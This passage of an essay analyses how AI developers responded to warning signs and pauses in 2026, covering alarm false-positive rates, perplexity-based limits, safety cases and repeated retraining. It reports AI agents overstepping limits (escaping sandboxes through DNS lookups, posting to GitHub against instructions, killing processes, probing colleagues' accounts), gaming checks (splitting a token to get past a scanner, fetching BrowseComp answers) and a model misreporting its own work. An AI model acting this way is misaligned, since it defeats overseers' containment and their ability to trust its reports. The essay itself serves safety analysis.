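The hull may have failed in milliseconds, but the warning sign came 11 months earlier, so OceanGate had plenty of time to act. The case is therefore much better evidence that people can fail to use a warning than that sudden failures come without one. The later dives probably made the sign easier to dismiss, since each safe return looked like evidence that the change in strain had been harmless.

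Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that OceanGate needed a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls to know exactly which readings were dangerous. A precautionary rule requires less knowledge. OceanGate could have committed to grounding the Titan after any permanent change in strain until someone had done a hull scan, which Lochridge had requested four years earlier. The company could have followed that rule without knowing when carbon fibre breaks.

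AI developers would find such a rule harder to apply because they have no equivalent of the scan. An alignment audit can find some faults, but nobody can yet inspect a model and establish that it is safe to resume. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, whereas fitting sensors to a hull doesn't change how it behaves.

The story also can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because it doesn't include hulls that showed a similar change and survived. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that engineers who dismiss a worrying sign from an AI might be right most of the time, but reply that this is not good enough when a single failure is lethal. This is the same argument as the inequality above.

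### Whose judgement counts

In his essay for Anthropic, Sam Bowman's standard is whether a sign makes well-informed experts think worse of a model's alignment. This standard can be applied without a mature theory, and an alarm with a 31 percent chance of being real easily meets it. The reaction starts with an investigation. Staff might read the training logs, test earlier saved versions of the model, or run a more thorough version of the test that raised the alarm.

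Bowman's standard leaves open which experts count. OceanGate, for example, had a well-informed expert and fired him. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves, so experts will never reach a consensus about any single observation. Bowman doesn't ask for a consensus, but a developer could still satisfy the wording of his standard by listening only to its own optimistic experts.

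He also says these judgements must take account of competition and regulation. A developer should investigate more risks, and more deeply, if it has reasonable assurance that others are not already taking much greater ones. This is realistic, since stopping achieves less when a rival carries on. But it means the same finding could stop one company and not another, and a company that cannot see its rivals' precautions can always assume the worst. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, described this problem in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They said OpenAI increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

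### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

A rule fixed in advance leaves less room for such arguments. Since August, OpenAI has expected staff paged about a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff had looked for a reason to stop.

In the example with 29 alarms, suppose staff can clear 80 percent of the false ones in half an hour and never clear a real one by mistake. They would then pause for nine real alarms and about four false ones, so 69 percent of the pauses would be for a real danger. If they wrongly cleared three of the nine real alarms, the system would catch only 60 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent. The rule works only if staff apply the word "conclusively" strictly, even when they are tired and the run is expensive.

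"Expected to pause" is also weaker than it may sound. In OpenAI's wording, people still have to stop the run, although The Next Web reported that it stops if staff cannot clear the alert. OpenAI pages three teams but names no single person who must give the order. The time allowed for a pause also starts only when the alert is issued. OpenAI aims to issue it within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up the activity, so an hour could pass with both targets met.

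The rule works well for a definite event, such as an agent reaching a server it should not be able to reach. It is much less useful for an ambiguous audit result, which nobody can settle in half an hour.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed a limit that would apply before anyone saw misconduct. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers run the model on N tokens of text that they kept out of its training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually appeared. They then calculate:

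log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Researchers also use the term "pretraining loss" for a model's log-perplexity after its first phase of training.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's log-perplexity scores on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and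 monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these limits. They said the test for passing the first limit should be how well people can monitor the models.

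A limit of this kind does not depend on the model's behaviour, so it avoids the argument over whether the model meant what it did. But it is hard to know where to set the limit. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, went further, saying nobody on Earth had predicted it. Text also contains some randomness that no model can predict, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence. A model could therefore seem far from the limit when it was close to a dangerous ability.

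The proposal also has no enforcement yet. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.

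IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, a false alarm, and let through the more capable o3, a miss. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

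Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic's recent models give this worry some support, since those with more pretraining did slightly better on its automated tests of misalignment. But Kaplan cautions that growing evaluation awareness complicates the comparison. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train, and might then pass it in a larger step when it was lifted.

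These objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman proposed that. Pachocki's own list of weaknesses includes gains made outside pretraining. Kaplan would add capability tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. If developers had to stop at whichever limit they reached first, a model like o3 could no longer pass on its loss alone. Each added measure would also bring its own false alarms. No choice of measure can solve the problem of verification, but Kaplan's suggestion of having outside auditors work inside the companies would help.

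### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

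Altman said shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. thezvi saw another warning about misalignment and argued that several people at different levels should be able to veto the training, use and release of a model. The evidence fits both readings, because a model that misreports its own work is both a bad product and a worrying one, which probably made the decision easier. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. A fault that customers did not mind or could not see would be a harder test of the company.

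The decision meets Bowman's standard, because the model was less well aligned than OpenAI had expected based on its predecessor. Nobody had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by stopping, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and the company hoped to train the same base model further for later versions.

### Anthropic's case for carrying on

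Anthropic had decided the opposite in August, judging a pause unnecessary while its safeguards held. The argument is sound in form. Better safeguards lower the chance that an alarm will end in catastrophe, so a developer that has them can reasonably stop less often. Commenting on OpenAI's slowdown, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety bar rather than imposing a fixed delay. On that view, a company that already meets the bar has no reason to wait.

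Whether Anthropic had met its own condition was open to dispute. The company had just begun to disclose its models' break-ins during tests. A defender could say that these came from a configuration mistake in the tests and did not involve the safeguards on ordinary work. A critic could answer that a sandbox with an unnoticed internet connection is a failed safeguard. The condition would be much more useful to outsiders if it specified in advance which observations would show that the safeguards had failed, and if someone other than Anthropic could judge whether they had.

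Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced in September that he was leaving because neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He objected to the race towards self-improving AI rather than to a fault in a particular model, so his departure is little evidence for or against the August safeguards.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did postpone the pretraining of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of safety than it had yet reached. The delay does not show that the August judgement was wrong, because the two decisions concerned different models.

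Amodei also proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Someone who does not profit from a release would then have the power to stop it, although a ban on release comes too late for a danger that appears in training.

### Whether warnings meet a shrug

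In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra without waiting for proof of Critical capability, and in September it held back a flagship model because of test results. Anthropic then delayed a training run, though no incident had prompted it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had met the warning signs so far with "more or less, a collective shrug", which is too strong as a description of 2026.

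A narrower version of the claim fits the evidence better. OpenAI's broadest stops came after agents had broken into another company or escaped onto the internet, and staff had let earlier, less obvious signs pass. For much of the year, industry leaders also asked governments and rivals to impose restraint that the leaders said they could not safely adopt alone. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to the signs. They argue that people will treat an AI's escape attempt as old news if it is only a little more competent than the last one.

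False alarms can have the same effect. Few of the sessions a monitor reads are dangerous, so the base rate is far lower than for whole models. If one session in 100,000 is dangerous and the alarm has the same error rates as before, only about one alarm in 2,200 is real. Someone who has cleared 2,000 false alarms will find it hard to examine the next alarm properly. OpenAI has already limited night-time paging because its monitors raise too many false alarms.

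A more sensitive alarm can therefore make a developer less safe. Suppose the alarm is changed to catch 99 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent, but it now sounds for 10 percent of safe models. The share of alarms that are real drops from 31 percent to 9 percent. If staff used to act on nine alarms in ten and now act on six in ten, the share of dangerous models they stop falls from 81 percent to 59 percent.

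Some people who work on AI safety similarly worry that the public may stop listening if researchers present every odd result as a sign of disaster. Keeping quiet about weak signs would preserve researchers' credibility but could hide a warning of real danger. Before it starts using an alarm, a developer could instead publish the false-alarm rate it expects. If it has said that it expects seven stops in ten to be unnecessary, an unnecessary stop is no reason to ignore the next alarm.

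## Judging what a pause achieves

Pausing a dangerous model only postpones the danger if its developer later restarts it unchanged. The restart is safer if the developer has found out what went wrong, fixed it, and tested the fix in a way that could have exposed a failure. OpenAI published enough about three of its pauses in 2026 to judge them by that standard.

### The long-horizon model

The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff earlier in the year could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but its persistence also caused trouble. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted them publicly on GitHub, where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. In another task, a scanner blocked the model after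 spotting an access token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

The pause applied only to internal use of this one model. During the pause, OpenAI retrained the model and built new tests from the failures that staff had seen. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after the model's return, the company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

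A replay of known failures is a sensible minimum but a weak test. OpenAI notes that the model does not always attempt the same thing twice, and the replay could not include failures that nobody had seen. Some of the low ratings also depended on luck. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, which did no damage only because the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments, and failed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if something prevents it. By that rule, the replay had found faults that still needed fixing.

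The repairs were also mostly limited to the area where staff had noticed the problem. At about the time the model returned, agents using a different model were breaking out of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, where the company was not running chain-of-thought monitors.

The pause also could not undo what had already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people working on the same problem had seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This leak was harmless, but a leaked password or a copied model would be just as hard to take back.

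### Two weeks in August

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It also gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to its newly secured computing environments.

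Individual research jobs could restart once they met the new security standard. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", but it did not specify what evidence would be enough. If the run later restarted, outsiders would not be able to tell whether OpenAI had obtained that evidence or had found waiting too expensive.

The escape of 20 September tested the repairs within five weeks. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that one compromised program or service alone could not provide access to the internet, although it was still introducing them in August. In September, a single gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups (the requests that turn a web address into a location on the network) allowed that access. The expanded monitoring worked better, raising an alert within 15 minutes.

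### Eleven days in September

After the escape, OpenAI stopped the run and then halted all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Work on other models continued. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was not paused, though OpenAI shelved it for separate reasons during the pause.

OpenAI made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on carrying out further attacks on its own defences. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the investigation found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through domain-name lookups. The monitoring system had not given some of these cases the expected severity. It had sometimes treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent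 had not got out, even though its requests had reached the outside world. If the pause had ended as soon as engineers closed the original gap, OpenAI might have missed this error.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents used unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

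This was a much better test than the summer replay because it looked for, and found, new failures. The result still leaves room for doubt. OpenAI said it had not found "a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without being detected by its monitors, which does not rule out a difficult route, and the company was judging its own repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

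Training resumed without live internet access, in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". In November, OpenAI still considered this the responsible approach, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

### Safety cases as a condition for restarting

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI had one for the training run that went wrong in September, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The escape disproved the first assumption, and the other lookups that monitoring had underrated cast doubt on the second.

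Writing down its assumptions made it easier for OpenAI to decide to stop, because the company could see that its reason for thinking the run was safe no longer held.

The company published guidelines for future safety cases while the pause was still in force. They cover containment, monitoring, reviews of the training data, checks on how the model behaves when it recognises a test, and worst-case stress tests. People who disagree with a decision to train should have a chance to explain how it might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the training run.

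OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation. thezvi approves of the list but doubts that completing it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because it relies on listing risks. This is a serious weakness when capability could jump suddenly, because a developer can answer every risk on the list and still restart a run that fails in some other way.

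Outside assessment came after the restart. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's part, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
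- strong tests and adversarial exercises do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

All four concern the models themselves, which OpenAI's attacks on its own network could not cover. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the arrangement falls short of a pledge Sam Altman made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

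### Repairs to containment and repairs to aims

Better containment and monitoring make a model's misbehavior less harmful or easier to catch, but only changes to the model can reduce its tendency to misbehave. OpenAI made both kinds of fixes, though it described those to containment and monitoring in more detail.

| Pause | Containment | Monitoring | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | None listed | Review of whole sessions, with the power to halt them | Training to remember instructions in long sessions and to act less without permission |
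| August | Stronger isolation of programs and networks | Coverage of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | Training for honesty, for stopping safely when a task is broken, and for distrusting unauthorised instructions |
| September | Two independent blocks, a short list of permitted lookups, and patched software | Detection of unusual lookups | Abandonment of the model, and a new run with added alignment measures and tests |

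The September incident shows why the difference matters. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, but its search tool returned irrelevant results. Before it reached the internet, it guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of search ability. It then downloaded the test's questions from OpenAI's stored copy of the web and looked for the answer there. Cutting off the live internet would not have prevented this cheating, because it was already happening inside the offline copy.

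Misconduct can also become much rarer without any change to the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems during the ExploitGym exercises. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. These are a valuable safeguard, but a developer that measured only the lower rate could easily believe it had repaired the model's aims, and would be surprised by its behavior if someone later ran it without those instructions.

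Some misconduct may have little to do with a model's aims. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions in long sessions, and that training them to retain instructions kept them within their limits for longer. A model that loses an instruction needs a different fix from one that retains it and works around it, as the long-horizon model did with the scanner.

### How far retraining carries over

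OpenAI reports that as the long-horizon model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely when staff used it. This is encouraging, but the tests came from the same kind of work that staff used the model for, so the result does not show how the model would behave in very different situations.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied that question at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a misconduct test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Other kinds of training generalized better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also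 helped.

If this holds for newer models, training on the kind of incident that prompted a pause is the most obvious way to use the pause but among the least effective. A developer that has just seen agents misuse stolen passwords will want to train its models on situations involving exposed passwords. OpenAI is doing this, among other things, though it acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says its priority is general techniques. It is harder to find training that improves behaviour in situations the developer did not anticipate.

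Anthropic's own researchers remain cautious about how well anyone can repair a model's alignment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Even when a repair passes separate audits, they show only that it works on the model the auditors examined. They don't test the sharp left turn, which is the claim that such repairs will fail when the model becomes much more capable.

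### Selection pressure

Repeatedly repairing a model selects for versions that pass the developer's checks, whether or not they are aligned. Each time the developer catches a fault, retrains the model and checks it again, the new version may pass because the fault is gone or because the checks can no longer detect it. The developer keeps it in either case.

In his essay for Anthropic, Bowman estimates how many cycles a set of checks, which he calls bumpers, can survive. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the bumpers he lists could plausibly go through thousands of cycles without seriously weakening them. With only two or three bumpers and some bad luck, a handful of cycles could be enough to produce a model that evades them. He has little confidence in these numbers, which also depend on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

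A simple calculation shows how the gap could be so large. Suppose each cycle has a 20 percent chance of hiding a fault from any one check instead of removing it, and that these chances are independent. With k checks, the chance that at least one fault has become invisible to all of them after n cycles is:

1 − (1 − 0.2^k)^n

With two checks, that chance is already about 18 percent after five cycles. With six, it is only about 6 percent after 1,000 cycles. (The 20 percent is invented.)

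The estimate of thousands of cycles therefore depends on the checks being almost independent. If a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that affects all six, the chance of a hidden fault is about 2 percent per cycle and more than 50 percent over 35 cycles. Evaluation awareness could be such a cause, since retraining might teach a model to recognise tests in general.

Bowman suggests reducing the pressure by introducing new bumpers after many rounds of repair, because the earlier rounds cannot have selected for models that evade the new ones. Developers can also reduce it by keeping some checks out of training, as OpenAI does with its chain-of-thought monitors.

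By abandoning the model in the September incident, OpenAI avoided one more cycle of this kind. The training reward had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, so the company could have continued training and watched for the behaviour to become rarer. It would then have had to judge whether the model had lost the habit or learned to hide it. Starting again is expensive and does not remove the pressure completely, because the developer uses what it learned from the old run to design the new one.

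### Whether time helps without a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Apollo fire suggests a more basic objection to pausing, which is that more time may achieve little if developers have no theory of what to fix.

Bowman accepts much of the premise. He expects the alignment of early human-level systems to resemble today's machine learning engineering more than aerospace engineering, so developers will not be very confident in what they are doing. He also thinks a deep understanding could take many years, which developers will not have because of competition. He proposes becoming as good as possible at trial and error. But he adds that alignment might still be slow and expensive, with each repair requiring the developer to discard much of a training run. His plan would then work only if competitors and regulators gave developers the time.

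The events of 2026 count against the objection on containment and monitoring. Engineers can see that a message has left a closed network without a theory of the model's aims. In 11 days, OpenAI found and closed routes out that it had not known about. The August work on monitoring had also helped it notice the escape quickly.

The objection is much stronger for aims. OpenAI could say when a research job was secure enough to restart, but not how much evidence of alignment its largest run needed. Another two weeks would not have been enough to set that standard. A longer pause might be, if researchers used it to study the models they already had. A developer could also use those models as research assistants, but GPT-6 Astra's unusually poor work on safety research is a reason not to rely too heavily on their help.

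The repairs to containment are also limited because OpenAI could test them only against today's models. A pause after today's incidents makes them less likely to recur. It would help with a sharp left turn mainly if the developer gained better ways to notice the change during the pause, or refused to restart until it had them.

### When only one developer stops

When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to. A pause by one company can make that company's models safer, but it does little to make other companies' models safer.

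Suppose five developers each run a 10 percent risk that their next model causes a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent. If one developer pauses and halves its risk, that chance falls only to 38 percent. If all five do the same, it falls to 23 percent.

Some benefits of a lone pause spread to other companies. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers then released corrected versions that any company could install, including rivals that had not paused. Improvements in training spread only if the AI developer publishes them. Bowman thinks AI developers should share what they learn from each warning sign, so that others can avoid the same danger and governments can respond.

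A pause by the leading company can also make it easier for others to slow down. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. A company following this rule gives up little if its rivals also wait, and can respond if they don't. Thezvi did not ask Anthropic to commit publicly, because agreements between competitors can raise legal problems.

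Governments could impose a pause instead, but a court order against one company would have the same weakness as a voluntary pause by one company. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT further until outside parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry.

When Altman announced the August pause, he called for common safety standards and said OpenAI would continue its own safety work in the meantime, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. If that body agreed on what a developer must show before restarting a paused run, a company that stopped would at least know that its rivals would have to meet the same requirements if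 they paused.
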